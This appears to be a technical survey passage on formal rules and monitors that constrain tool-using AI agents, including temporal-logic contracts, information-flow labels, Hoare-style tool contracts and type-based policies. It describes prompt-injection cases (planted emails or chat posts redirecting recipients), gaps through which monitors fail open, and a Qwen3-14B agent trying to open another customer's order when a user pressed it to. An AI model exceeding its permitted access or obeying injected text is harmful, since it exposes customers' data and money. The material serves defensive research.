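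Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 agents on 20 tasks in a simulated home, with one to five constraints at a time. With the constraints only in the prompt, the agents obeyed all of them in 54% to 62% of runs, depending on the type of constraint and how carefully it was worded. With Safety Chip and expert-checked formulas, they obeyed them in every run and completed 98% of the tasks. Without the expert check, the share of safe runs fell to 84% in one set of experiments and 94% in the other. The monitor was the same, so the drop shows how much the guarantee depends on translating the constraints into formulas correctly.

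### ContrAgent's assumptions and guarantees

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues (September 2026), applies LTLf to tool calls. Its atoms come from a fixed vocabulary of tests, such as whether the agent calls a given tool, whether a result matches a pattern and whether the caller has a given permission. Other atoms compare a number with a bound, which makes counting much easier than in plain temporal logic. In Safety Chip, "you can visit hallway at most three times" became a formula with ten temporal operators. ContrAgent keeps a counter outside the automaton, so the same rule becomes `G(count <= 3)`.

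Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with two formulas: an assumption about what the agent's environment must provide, and a guarantee about what the agent must do in return. For example, the assumption might be that the returns system always provides a valid refund limit, and the guarantee that the agent never exceeds it. An assumption may test only what the environment determines, such as tool results, user input and permissions, while a guarantee may also test the agent's own calls.

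The separation helps the shop to find the cause of a failure. At each point in a session, a contract has one of three values:

| Value | Condition |
|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption is permanently violated. |
| FAIL | The guarantee is permanently violated, and the assumption is not. |
| ACTIVE | Neither is permanently violated. |

If the returns system sends an unreadable limit, the contract becomes IDLE and the report points to the returns system. If the limit was valid and the agent proposes to exceed it, the contract becomes FAIL and the report points to the agent. A contract can be ACTIVE while something the agent should do, such as a confirmation, is still outstanding. ContrAgent blocks any event that would take a contract out of ACTIVE. If that event is a tool result, ContrAgent can withhold the result from the agent but can't undo what the tool has already done.

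#### The residual formula

The full automaton for a formula can be large, so ContrAgent doesn't build it in advance. It keeps a residual formula, which states what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and rewrites it after each event. The rewriting relies on equivalences such as this one: `p U q` is true now if `q` is true now, or if `p` is true now and `p U q` is true from the next position on. For the kettle session, the residuals are:

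| After | Strong approval rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|
| `authenticate`, `get_order` | `(not refund) U approved` | `G(refund -> F confirm)` |
| `approve` | `true` | `G(refund -> F confirm)` |
| `refund` | `true` | `F confirm and G(refund -> F confirm)` |
| `send_confirmation` | `true` | `G(refund -> F confirm)` |

The refund adds the obligation `F confirm`, and the email removes it. If the agent had issued the refund without approval, the residual of the approval rule would have become `false`, and ContrAgent would have blocked the call. The work per event doesn't grow with trace length, and the median check took less than a millisecond in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

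The method is slightly less precise than the full automaton. Any violation that ContrAgent reports is real, but it may report one later than the automaton would. ContrAgent reports a permanent violation when the residual simplifies to `false`, but some formulas that no trace can satisfy don't simplify that far. Suppose a contract forbids emails once a customer has opted out and requires a confirmation email after each refund. If the customer opts out after the refund but before the confirmation, the residual contains `F confirm and G(not confirm)`. No continuation can satisfy both parts, but a program that only applies simple rewriting rules may not reduce the formula to `false`.

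#### Conflicts among contracts

Before deployment, ContrAgent checks whether any trace satisfies all the contracts' assumptions and guarantees at once. If none does, it lists the smallest sets of contracts that conflict. For example, if one contract contains the strong approval rule and another, written for a trial period, forbids any call to `approve`, ContrAgent would report that pair. With the weak approval rule, it would find no conflict, because a session without refunds satisfies both contracts. The agent would then never be able to make a refund, but this check would not detect the problem.

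A test of this kind also misses conflicts that arise only in some sessions. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a ticket office with two rules. A customer who pays must later receive a ticket, and no session may contain both a ticket and a cancellation. Many sessions satisfy both rules. But once a customer has paid and then cancelled, no continuation of the session can satisfy both, because the payment requires a ticket and the cancellation forbids it.

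If each rule has its own monitor, neither monitor reports a permanent violation at that point. One reports that the ticket is outstanding, and the other that its rule currently holds. A monitor for the combined formula reports a permanent violation as soon as the customer cancels, so it could block the cancellation. ContrAgent monitors its contracts separately, so it can identify which contract an event breaks, but without the early warning a combined monitor gives.

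### LeanGuard's past-time rules

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, write rules that look backward from the proposed call. Their system, announced in November 2026, uses Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its rules have three temporal operators:

| Operator | True if | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| `previous p` | `p` was true at the preceding relevant event | The last thing the agent did with this order was to read it. |
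| `once p` | `p` was true at some earlier event | The returns system has approved a refund. |
| `p since q` | `p` has stayed true since an event at which `q` was true | Nobody has changed the order since the agent read it. |

A rule's author can limit each operator to a time window, such as the last ten minutes, and to events that share a customer, a conversation or a resource. Suppose the agent gets approval for the kettle, looks up the lamp and then proposes the kettle refund. An operator that checks the previous event finds the approval if it is limited to the kettle order, but finds the lamp lookup if it covers the whole session. With the limit, the rule gives the same result however the agent interleaves its work on the two orders.

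In simplified notation, a policy for refunds might be:

```
permit    refund
require   once approved          (events for this order)
require   not once refund        (events for this order)
```

These rules apply only when the agent proposes a refund, so a session without refunds passes. "No refund before approval" therefore gets its weak reading by default. However, the operators can't require the agent to confirm a refund afterward. A rule could refuse a second refund until the agent has confirmed the first, but it would have no effect on an agent that made one refund and stopped.

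LeanGuard admits a call if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable prohibition holds and every test runs without an error. The last condition closes the gap that missing fields leave in Microsoft's draft engine. If a refund call has no amount, LeanGuard treats the missing field as an error, so even a test such as "not (amount > 42)" can't let the call through.

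It also records an admitted call in the history before the tool runs. If the payment provider times out and the agent tries again, the first refund is already in the history, even though nobody knows yet whether the money went out. The rule against a second refund therefore blocks the retry.

### What LeanGuard's proof covers

Software that evaluates such rules can easily contain mistakes, such as checking one event too far back or measuring a ten-minute window from the wrong event when one operator is nested inside another. Sankar and colleagues ruled out these mistakes by defining the meaning of the rules separately from the program and proving that the program always follows the definition.

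The separate definition uses a Lean library for temporal logic described in *LeanLTL* (Vin, Miller and Fremont, 2025). To connect it with backward-looking rules, Sankar and colleagues reverse the history. When the agent proposes the kettle refund, the reversed history is `approve`, `get_order`, `authenticate`. Moving forward along this list goes back in time, so "previous" becomes "next", "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until". Ordinary LTLf does not include time windows and scopes, so the researchers add definitions for them.

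The central theorem is that for every formula, interpretation of its atoms and history, the program returns true exactly when the reversed history satisfies the formula. Further theorems extend this result to the complete decision about a call, including error handling. Lean checks all the proofs when the shop builds its policy, so checking them never delays the agent. A script rejects any theorem that depends on a nonstandard axiom or on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

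Writing policies in Lean also makes it possible, after LeanGuard rejects a call, for a Lean program to search for a similar call and prove that the policy permits it. If a customer has spent $60 of a $100 budget and the agent proposes to spend another $70, the search can return a call that spends $40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. So far the researchers have run this search only on recorded sessions, where it found a permitted alternative for about a third of the calls that failed because of their arguments.

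The theorem doesn't show that the rules are the right ones, since it would also hold for a policy that allowed a hundred refunds per order. It holds for any interpretation of the atoms, so it doesn't guarantee that the code behind `approved` tests for an approval. A language model drafted the rules for the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, and people corrected them. There are 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. They cover only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce, and two of them are stricter than those policies.

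Like any monitor, LeanGuard also depends on having correct facts and on every consequential call passing through it. The proof assumes that both conditions hold. An adapter program reads the facts from the shop's database.

Establishing customer consent was the least reliable step in the experiments. Many rules require the customer to confirm an action. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact call and lets the agent use it once, but it relies on another component to determine whether the customer confirmed. In the tests on τ²-bench, a separate language model, rather than a confirmation screen, did this by reading the conversation. An audit later found that some of the confirmations the model recorded were wrong and that LeanGuard had accepted them.

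## Rules that depend on data from earlier calls

In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer authenticates as Sophia Hernandez and asks for a refund on an order that belongs to Ethan Thomas. She insists that Thomas's account is also hers and that she has forgotten its email address. An agent built on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model from 2025, authenticated her and then tried to open the order, despite AgentSpec rules the researchers had written from the shop's policy. The call satisfies the rule "authenticate before opening an order", but it would show her another customer's data.

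AgentSpec's Python predicates could have compared the two customers, so the failure lies in how the researchers encoded the policy. A temporal formula whose atoms only identify tools can't make that comparison, because the trace is `authenticate` and then `get_order` whether Sophia opens her own order or Ethan's. The shop could define separate atoms for each customer, but the automaton would then need a state for every customer, and another whenever somebody signed up. A practical rule has to carry the customer's ID from the result of one call to the check on a later one.

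### Agent-C's quantified rules

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, does this with rules that refer to the arguments and results of earlier calls. Adapted to the refund agent, its rule for opening orders is:

```
before(
  get_order(order=o), True,
  f: authenticate(email=.*),
  output(f) != "user not found"  &&  state(owner(o)) == output(f)
)
```

Before the agent calls `get_order` for an order `o`, it must have called `authenticate` with some email address. That call must have succeeded and returned a customer who owns `o`. `True` means that the rule covers all orders.

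`output(f)` is the recorded result of the earlier call, while `state(owner(o))` queries the shop's database. The tool's developer supplies a read-only function for the query, and Agent-C runs it before the proposed call. The query is necessary because the trace doesn't show who owns the order until `get_order` returns, and by then the agent has read the order.

The language has five temporal predicates, which a rule's author can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

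| Predicate | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `forall` | Every call to a tool meets a condition. | No refund exceeds $42. |
| `exists` | Some call to a tool meets a condition. | The agent authenticates someone. |
| `before` | Every call of one kind has a matching call before it. | Every refund has an earlier approval for the same order. |
| `after` | Every call of one kind has a matching call after it. | Every refund has a later confirmation for the same order. |
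| `seq` | A call of one kind occurs, and a matching call occurs later. | The agent opens an order and later refunds it. |

The LTLf formula for confirmations let one email count for two refunds. In Agent-C, the `after` rule can require the email and the refund to have the same order number, so each refunded order needs its own email. The rule `not seq(refund(order=a), True, refund(order=b), a == b)` forbids refunding the same order twice.

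The language limits what a rule can check. A condition in `after` can't test the result of the later call, because that result doesn't exist yet, so the shop can require a confirmation but can't require that it succeed. The rule for opening orders also accepts any earlier authentication, even if another customer has authenticated since. The language has no direct way to exclude that case, because temporal predicates can't contain one another.

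#### From a rule to a solver query

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is" to the usual connectives. The rule for opening orders becomes:

```
for every t:
  if   tool(t) = get_order
  then there is an earlier t' with
         tool(t')   = authenticate
         result(t') != "user not found"
         result(t') = owner(order(t))
```

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to a description of the trace so far. It then uses Z3, an SMT solver, to check whether any continuation would give a complete trace that satisfies the rules. A refund that has not yet been confirmed passes, because the solver can add the confirmation later in the trace. If Sophia's agent proposes to open Ethan's order, no later call can supply the missing authentication, so the solver finds no valid continuation and Agent-C rejects the call. In terms of the four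 verdicts, the call would make the rule permanently violated.

When the model stops, Agent-C adds an event that marks the end of all tool calls and queries the solver again. If a confirmation is missing, the rules can no longer be satisfied, and Agent-C records that the session ended in error. Agent-C rejects a proposed call if the solver fails to find an answer, which can happen because no general method can answer every question in this logic. In the experiments, the solver had two minutes for each query.

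Other systems use similar logics. *AgentLTL* has quantifiers that range over values in the trace, such as file names, so its rules can require the agent to write back every file it reads. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies existing monitors for first-order temporal logic to rules such as "an irreversible action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object". A monitor can check this rule only if the trace records approvals and the objects they apply to, so the paper treats such records as a prerequisite for enforcement.

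### Sapien's automaton with stored results

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google whose policies list the permitted sequences of calls. A language model writes a policy for each task, using an extended form of regular expressions:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a . b` | `a`, then `b` |
| `a + b` | either `a` or `b` |
| `a*` | `a` any number of times |
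| `a \|\| b` | both, with their steps interleaved in any order |
| `a@x` | `a`, with its arguments and result stored in `x` |
| `a(k=PREDICATE(p))` | `a`, if the Python function `p` accepts argument `k` |

For the kettle, the policy might be:

```
authenticate@who . get_order@ord
  . approve(order=PREDICATE(own_order))@ok
  . refund(order=PREDICATE(approved_order), amount=PREDICATE(at_most_price))
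  . send_confirmation
```

Here `own_order` would check that the order in `ord` belongs to the customer in `who`, and that the agent is requesting approval for that order. The stored results include the owner only after `get_order` has run, so this policy would prevent a refund to Sophia but would not stop the agent from reading Ethan's order. To prevent that too, someone would have to write a predicate that queries the shop's database, as Agent-C's rule does.

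Sapien allows a call if the trace, with that call added, is the beginning of some permitted sequence, so it forbids anything the expression doesn't include. The agent may stop at any point, so the policy can't force it to send the confirmation.

#### Two tasks in one inbox

Storing results makes the automaton more complicated, as one of Tiffany and colleagues' examples shows. A user wants the agent to forward an invoice from a company called Acme to the accounting department and to answer a question from Bob. In simplified form, the policy is:

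```
   (search_emails@inv . forward_email(email_id=PREDICATE(is_acme_invoice)))
|| (search_emails@bob . reply_email(email_id=PREDICATE(is_from_bob)))
```

The agent might look for the invoice by searching for "Acme", "invoice" or something else, so the policy doesn't restrict the search terms. A search could therefore belong to either of the two tasks. Sapien follows both possibilities, and for each one it keeps a configuration, which consists of a state of the automaton and the results stored so far. In the table below, "1/0" means the agent has completed one step of the forwarding task and none of the replying task.

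| Call | Active configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 0/0, nothing stored |
| 1. Search for "Bob" | 1/0 with `inv` = call 1 |
| | 0/1 with `bob` = call 1 |
| 2. Search for "Acme" | 1/1 with `inv` = call 1, `bob` = call 2 |
| | 1/1 with `inv` = call 2, `bob` = call 1 |
| 3. Forward email 9 | 2/1 with `inv` = call 2, `bob` = call 1 |
| 4. Reply to email 7 | 2/2 with `inv` = call 2, `bob` = call 1 |

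After the second search, both configurations are in the same state. An ordinary automaton would merge them, because its state alone determines what may happen next. Sapien keeps both, because they permit different calls. Email 9 is an Acme invoice from the second search, so only the configuration in which `inv` holds that search permits forwarding it. Sapien drops the other and then checks the reply against the search for Bob. Sapien rejects any call that no configuration permits.

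The number of configurations can grow quickly with the number of tasks. If each task begins with an unrestricted search, three searches lead to six configurations for three tasks, and five searches lead to 120 for five tasks.

Sapien can also store an unlimited number of results. In `(read_email@emails)*`, the variable `emails` holds a list of every email the agent has read, so a later predicate can limit forwarding to messages on that list.

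### CaMeL, Fides and the origin of a value

Agent-C and Sapien check a value by comparing it with a record. This works for an order number but is harder when the agent extracts an address from a long document or writes a summary, because no record contains the right answer. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and Fides from Microsoft, instead label each value with its origin. Their rules can then prevent untrusted data from determining, for example, who receives a message.

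#### CaMeL

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL separates an agent's plan from the material the agent reads. One model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a program in restricted Python. Another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns a structured value such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

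One such program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the second model extract Bob's address, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a call to the program, but can make the second model return a different address. CaMeL therefore stores each value's sources and permitted readers with the value. Before the message is sent, a Python function checks this information and can reject an address that came from the channel.

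*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models these labels mathematically and shows that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the interpreter so that a value keeps its label when one agent passes it to another.

#### Fides

In Fides, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses each call as it goes instead of writing the whole plan first. Every value has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. A value computed from several others is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

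A language model's output can depend on anything in its context, so one untrusted email there would make all of the model's later calls untrusted. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the model only their names. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Summarize ...", input=#read_emails_0)
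send_message(to=colleague, message=#query_llm_0)
```

A separate model without tools writes the summary, and the main model never sees the emails or the summary. The main model's choice of tool and recipient is therefore trusted, but the message is not. A rule for `send_message` can require a trusted call and recipient while allowing any message. The emails can still affect the summary, for instance if one contains an instruction to leave it empty.

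Some tasks require the main model to learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Fides can limit the answer to yes or no and include this limit in the label. A policy may then allow a call that depends on the answer, because an attacker who controls the email can change only one bit.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks, and none succeeded against Fides with the checks on. However, they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The experiment therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether a company would label its own data correctly.

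Adding label checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but its success rate on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% even without an attack. Fides completed 52.5% of these tasks with the checks on. Many of the tasks it didn't complete require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids if the file is untrusted.

Fides's labels track where data goes but not how it affects the agent's decisions. If an agent sends a public message only when a secret file contains a certain name, anyone who sees the message and knows this rule can tell that the file contains the name. Preventing this would require forbidding almost every publicly visible call after the agent has read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

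Labels can also differ between runs that have the same trace. A rule may permit a call in one run and forbid the same call with the same address in another, depending on how the agent obtained the address. A monitor with access only to the calls and their results can't enforce such a rule, so CaMeL and Fides have to control how the agent itself handles data.

### What each kind of rule can distinguish

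The kinds of rules that work from the trace alone form a rough order. Each row below adds a rule that the rows above it can't express:

| Kind of rule | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tool list | The agent never issues a gift card. |
| Argument predicate | No refund exceeds $42. |
| Finite automaton | No refund comes before an approval. |
| Automaton with stored values | The agent refunds only the order it opened last. |
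| Automaton with stored values and counters | The total refunded never exceeds the total approved. |
| Arbitrary code | No order's refunds add up to more than its price, however many orders the session involves. |

An automaton can sometimes enforce a cap on a total without a counter. If the shop limits total refunds in a session to $42, the automaton could have one state for each of the 4,201 permitted totals in cents. Comparing refunds with approvals requires a counter because neither total has a fixed limit. The last rule requires a separate total for each order, so it needs a table that can grow during the session.

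Agent-C doesn't fit neatly into this ordering. It can forbid a second refund on any order in a session of any length, whereas an automaton that stores a fixed number of order numbers eventually has to discard some. But Agent-C's temporal predicates can't add up an unlimited number of refunds, even though this takes only one counter. A rule that needs the total would have to query it from the shop's database.

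#### What can be checked before deployment

A program can determine less in advance about more expressive kinds of rules. Someone who maintains a policy most needs to know whether any trace satisfies it and whether a new version permits the same traces as the old one.

For tool lists, both questions can be answered immediately. For argument predicates, an SMT solver can answer them if the tests are simple enough, as in Cedar. For finite automata, a program can always answer both. It answers the first by looking for a path to an accepting state, and the second by running the two policies' automata side by side and looking for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. Given the strong and weak approval rules, it would find a session in which the agent authenticates a customer and stops. The main difficulty is that a short temporal formula can produce a very large automaton.

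Comparing automata is harder when they store values. If an automaton only tests whether values are equal, a program can still determine whether any trace satisfies it. But if several configurations may be active at once, as in Sapien, no program can compare every pair of such automata. An automaton with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero can simulate any computer program, so no program can determine in general whether any trace satisfies it. The same is true of arbitrary code.

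Tiffany and colleagues accept this loss. They point out that languages designed for advance analysis restrict their tests to simple equality, while Sapien runs its predicates only on actual values and so can use any Python function. Each Sapien policy governs a single task, so nobody has to maintain it for years or compare its versions. The loss would matter more for a shop's permanent refund policy.

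*Trident* (2026) fixes the form of a rule before the agent reads anything untrusted, so that some analysis remains possible. Its policies are automata with stored values. In one example, an agent has to pay a caterer whose name appears only in an email. A template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to an account from the company's vendor records. Trident checks in advance that every account the template could accept is within the task's limits, and fills in the actual account later. The email can influence which approved vendor gets paid, but it can't introduce a new account. The template can only cap the amount, because the amount has no trusted source.

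Before the agent starts, Agent-C can test for contradictory rules by checking the empty trace, which fails if no trace satisfies the rules. Like ContrAgent's check for conflicts, this test doesn't show whether the policy ever allows a refund. To find out, the shop could temporarily add an `exists` rule that requires a refund and run the check again.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, analyzes a single plan instead of a whole policy. It converts the program written by CaMeL's planning model into a finite-state model in which each value's origin is an ordinary atom. A rule such as "the agent never sends money if untrusted data determined the recipient or the amount" can then be written in temporal logic, and a model checker tests it on every path through the program before any tool runs. If the rule fails, the planning model receives the offending path and can repair the program. Because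 the number of times a loop will run isn't known in advance, CaMeLoT allows for any number of repetitions and may reject a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values can only be checked when the program runs.

Python's dynamic types and exceptions make it hard to prove where data will go, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has agents write Scala instead, and a type checker tests the data flow before the code runs. Agents can then use recursive functions, which CaMeL's restricted Python excludes.

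## Types, preconditions and postconditions for tools

Rules about an agent's trace treat each tool only as a name with arguments and a result. A specification for a single tool can describe what the tool does to the shop's database by stating when an agent may call it and what the call changes.

### What an argument schema guarantees

Every tool that a model can call already has a weak specification, its argument schema. In simplified form, the schema for `refund` might be:

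```
refund
  order    text, exactly four digits      required
  amount   number, above 0, at most 42    required
```

Software can check a call against this schema without access to the shop's data. It rejects a malformed call, such as one with no amount. It also rejects a $50 refund for exceeding the cap, which it can check because the cap is a constant.

The schema accepts a refund on order 9999 even if the order doesn't exist, belongs to someone other than the logged-in customer, or has already been refunded. These facts depend on the database at the time of the call, so a call that is right at noon may be wrong a minute later. The schema also doesn't restrict what the tool does. A tool that ignored the amount and always paid out $1,000 could have the same schema.

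### A Hoare triple for a refund

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for the missing part. The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For a refund, with `old(x)` for the value of `x` before the call, a triple might be:

```
{ order o exists
  owner(o) = the authenticated customer
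  approved(o) = a
  refunded(o) = 0 }

refund(order=o, amount=a)

{ if the result is "paid":       refunded(o) = a
  if the result is "declined":   refunded(o) = 0
  for every other order p:       refunded(p) = old(refunded(p))
  for every order p:             owner(p) = old(owner(p)) }
```

The last two lines are a frame condition, which states what must stay unchanged. Without the first of these lines, a tool that refunded the kettle and every other order in the database would satisfy the triple. A full list of unchanged facts would be endless, so specifications usually list what a tool may change and require everything else to stay the same.

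The agent or its monitor must ensure that the precondition holds before a call, and the tool's developer must ensure that the postcondition then holds afterwards. If the agent calls `refund` when the precondition is false, the triple guarantees nothing about what happens. ContrAgent's contracts divide responsibility in a similar way, but over whole traces rather than single calls.

Triples can replace some rules about order. If `approve` has the postcondition `approved(o) = a`, and nothing else can make that true, the approval has to come before the refund. If the returns system then withdraws the approval, a rule that requires an earlier approval in the trace still allows the refund, but the precondition does not. A triple covers only one call, so it can't require the agent to send a confirmation later.

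Of the two conditions, a monitor can test only the precondition before the shop pays.

### ToolGate's symbolic state

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a triple to every tool. It keeps a symbolic state, which is a table of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. For the refund agent, the table might contain `customer = C207` after the customer is successfully authenticated.

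When the model signals that it needs a tool, ToolGate searches the tool library and ranks the candidates by relevance. It removes those whose preconditions the table doesn't satisfy, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring the more relevant. After the tool runs, ToolGate checks the result against the postcondition. If the result passes, ToolGate updates the table and shows the result to the model. Otherwise it discards the result and leaves the table unchanged.

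Liu and colleagues tested the system on MCP-Universe, a benchmark with tasks in navigation, code repositories and financial analysis. They also switched off each check in turn. The average success rates were:

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| No precondition check | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| No postcondition check | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Neither check | 37.6% | 27.2% |

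The best competing method reached 51.5% and 34.2%, so ToolGate's advantage comes from the contracts and not from its search procedure.

The checks rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% after. The largest group, 8.4% of calls, contained invented values, such as an ID that didn't exist. Another 5.1% had badly formed arguments, and 6.3% returned nothing. A schema for arguments and another for results would catch most of the calls in these two groups, so part of the gain probably doesn't need a symbolic state.

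These experiments measure whether contracts help an agent finish its work, not whether they prevent harm. Discarding a bad result is safe when the tool only looks something up. But if `refund` pays the customer and returns a garbled receipt, ToolGate's table would still show no refund, so the precondition for a second payment would still hold.

### Contract2Tool and inferred contracts

*Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to write the contracts. Each contract lists the facts a tool requires, the facts it produces and a risk level. The contract for `refund` might list `customer_id`, `order_id` and `approval` as required and `refund_receipt` as produced. The contract names these facts but not their values, so it can't require that the approval be for the order being refunded.

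A filter then uses the contracts to find the tool that would bring the agent closer to its goal, and shows the agent only that tool. Suresh Babu and Iyer tested this on 102 simulated calendar, email and file tasks with a library of 100 invented tools. Four models completed an average of 77.5% of the tasks when shown every tool. With the filter, they completed 99.0% using hand-written contracts and 98.0% using the best inferred contracts. Showing one tool instead of 100 also cut the text the models processed by about 90%.

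A contract that is too strict hides a tool the agent needs (over-filtering), and one that is too loose exposes tools that are irrelevant or premature (under-filtering). When Claude Opus 4.8 inferred contracts from documentation alone, the filter showed the right next tool at 84.1% of steps, a wrong one at 8.1% and none at 7.8%. In a typical mistake, the models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool required an event identifier, so the filter did not connect the search to that tool.

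When the model also had records of the state before and after each tool ran, the filter showed the right tool at every step. This result is less impressive than it looks because the records came mainly from correct solutions to tasks in the benchmark, so they probably contained the connections that the test required.

The test also reveals some errors better than others. An agent that can't see the tool it needs gets stuck, and somebody notices. A contract for `refund` that omitted the approval might cause no trouble until a customer asked for money the shop didn't owe. Working from documentation, the models also gave only 67% of tools the correct risk label on average. Suresh Babu and Iyer recommend that people review contracts for tools that send, delete or share anything.

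### Contracts around the model

The program that runs an agent also depends on the model, for example to pick a tool that exists or to judge whether an action is allowed. In the triple, C is then a call to a language model, and no postcondition is guaranteed unless the program checks it.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. It sorts the constraints in the code by when they apply and how strongly the program enforces them. The weakest enforcement is a request in the prompt, such as "refund at most $42". A code check that rejects larger amounts is stronger, and the strongest enforcement removes the ability to break the rule, for instance by not giving the agent a refund tool.

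The programs contained 5,017 constraints and enforced 78% of them in one of the two stronger ways. Constraints on how the program asks the model were the exception:

| When the constraint applies | Example | Enforced by the program | Needed but not fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | The input isn't empty. | 99% | 62% |
| In the request | The reply lists at most eight items. | 33% | 47% |
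| After the reply | The chosen tool is one the program offered. | at least 97% | 72% |

Some requests, such as "reason carefully", can't be turned into code. But 268 of the constraints that appeared only in prompts concerned the form of the reply, such as the length of a list, and a few lines of code could have checked them.

The last column required a separate measure of what each program needs, because missing checks can't be identified from the code alone. One language model described what each call had to achieve. A second, which never saw the code, derived the necessary constraints from that description. Other models extracted the constraints in the code and compared the two lists, and human reviewers checked the work. The programs did not fully meet 63% of the 2,699 necessary constraints. In most of these cases, a check existed but was incomplete.

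Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety feature that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call. The code that handles the reply can end in six ways, five of which allow the call.

Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every constraint they needed. The second figure is low partly because a typical call site needed about four constraints. If programs met each one independently 37% of the time, only about 2% of such sites would meet all four. Weng and colleagues found that 83% of the 1,697 gaps were in places where they could cause no security problem, and grouped the most serious of the rest into 60 distinct weaknesses. They triggered 38 of these in tests. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the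 original attack in all 38 cases, though a variant or another route remained possible in 15.

### Type signatures as the policy

The checks so far run beside the agent. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, instead have the agent write its actions as a program in Haskell, a language with a strict type system, and put the policy in the types of the functions it may use. For the refund agent, two of the signatures could be:

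```
approve :: Order -> Amount -> ShopIO (Maybe Approval)
refund  :: Approval -> ShopIO Receipt
```

`approve` takes an order and an amount, and returns an `Approval` if the returns system allows the refund. `refund` accepts only an `Approval`. The module that defines this type hides its constructor, so the agent's program can get an `Approval` only from `approve`. If the value contains the order and the amount, the program can't use an approval for a kettle to refund a lamp.

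A computation marked `ShopIO` may have outside effects only through the shop's operations. Haskell's ordinary function for writing files has a different type, so the type checker rejects a program that includes it. The agent can still sort, filter and calculate, because these have no outside effects.

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, type-checks each program before running any of it. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. The program may call the agent again with what it has learned so far, and the new agent must obey the same types. The researchers proved that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each call to an agent with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the reply and runs it. The result is an ordinary program, so the guarantee applies to it.

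In one experiment, agents searched for papers and wrote bibliographies. ELBA's types allowed only entries fetched from DBLP, a computer-science database. None of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The types guarantee that an entry came from DBLP, but not that the paper is relevant.

These signatures still let a program pass the same `Approval` to `refund` twice. Zhou and colleagues mention linear types, which can require a program to use a value exactly once, as a possible extension. Without linear types, `refund` has to check for reuse at run time. The paper's experiments on AgentDojo's Slack tasks also relied on run-time checks, using a Haskell library that labels data by origin, much as Fides does. They simulated a worst case in which any agent that read an attacker's text obeyed it. Up to 42% of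 attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them.

### Proof-carrying contracts

A type checker must decide by itself whether a program is acceptable, which limits the rules it can enforce. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the agent the harder task of proving that each tool call respects an agreement. The agent submits a Lean proof with the call, and a program named the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

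In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000 including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7. For each call, the Airlock works out the statement the agent must prove. This is roughly a Hoare triple with the agreement as both precondition and postcondition: if its clauses hold before the call, they hold during and after it, whatever the tool returns.

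The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the required statement is false, no proof exists, and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. Asking again returns the same 5, because the system keeps the first answer. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. That call fails for the same reason as the booking, without the Airlock having to detect the attack. Once the agent has booked the hotels and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that it has finished, and the Airlock releases its €300 fee.

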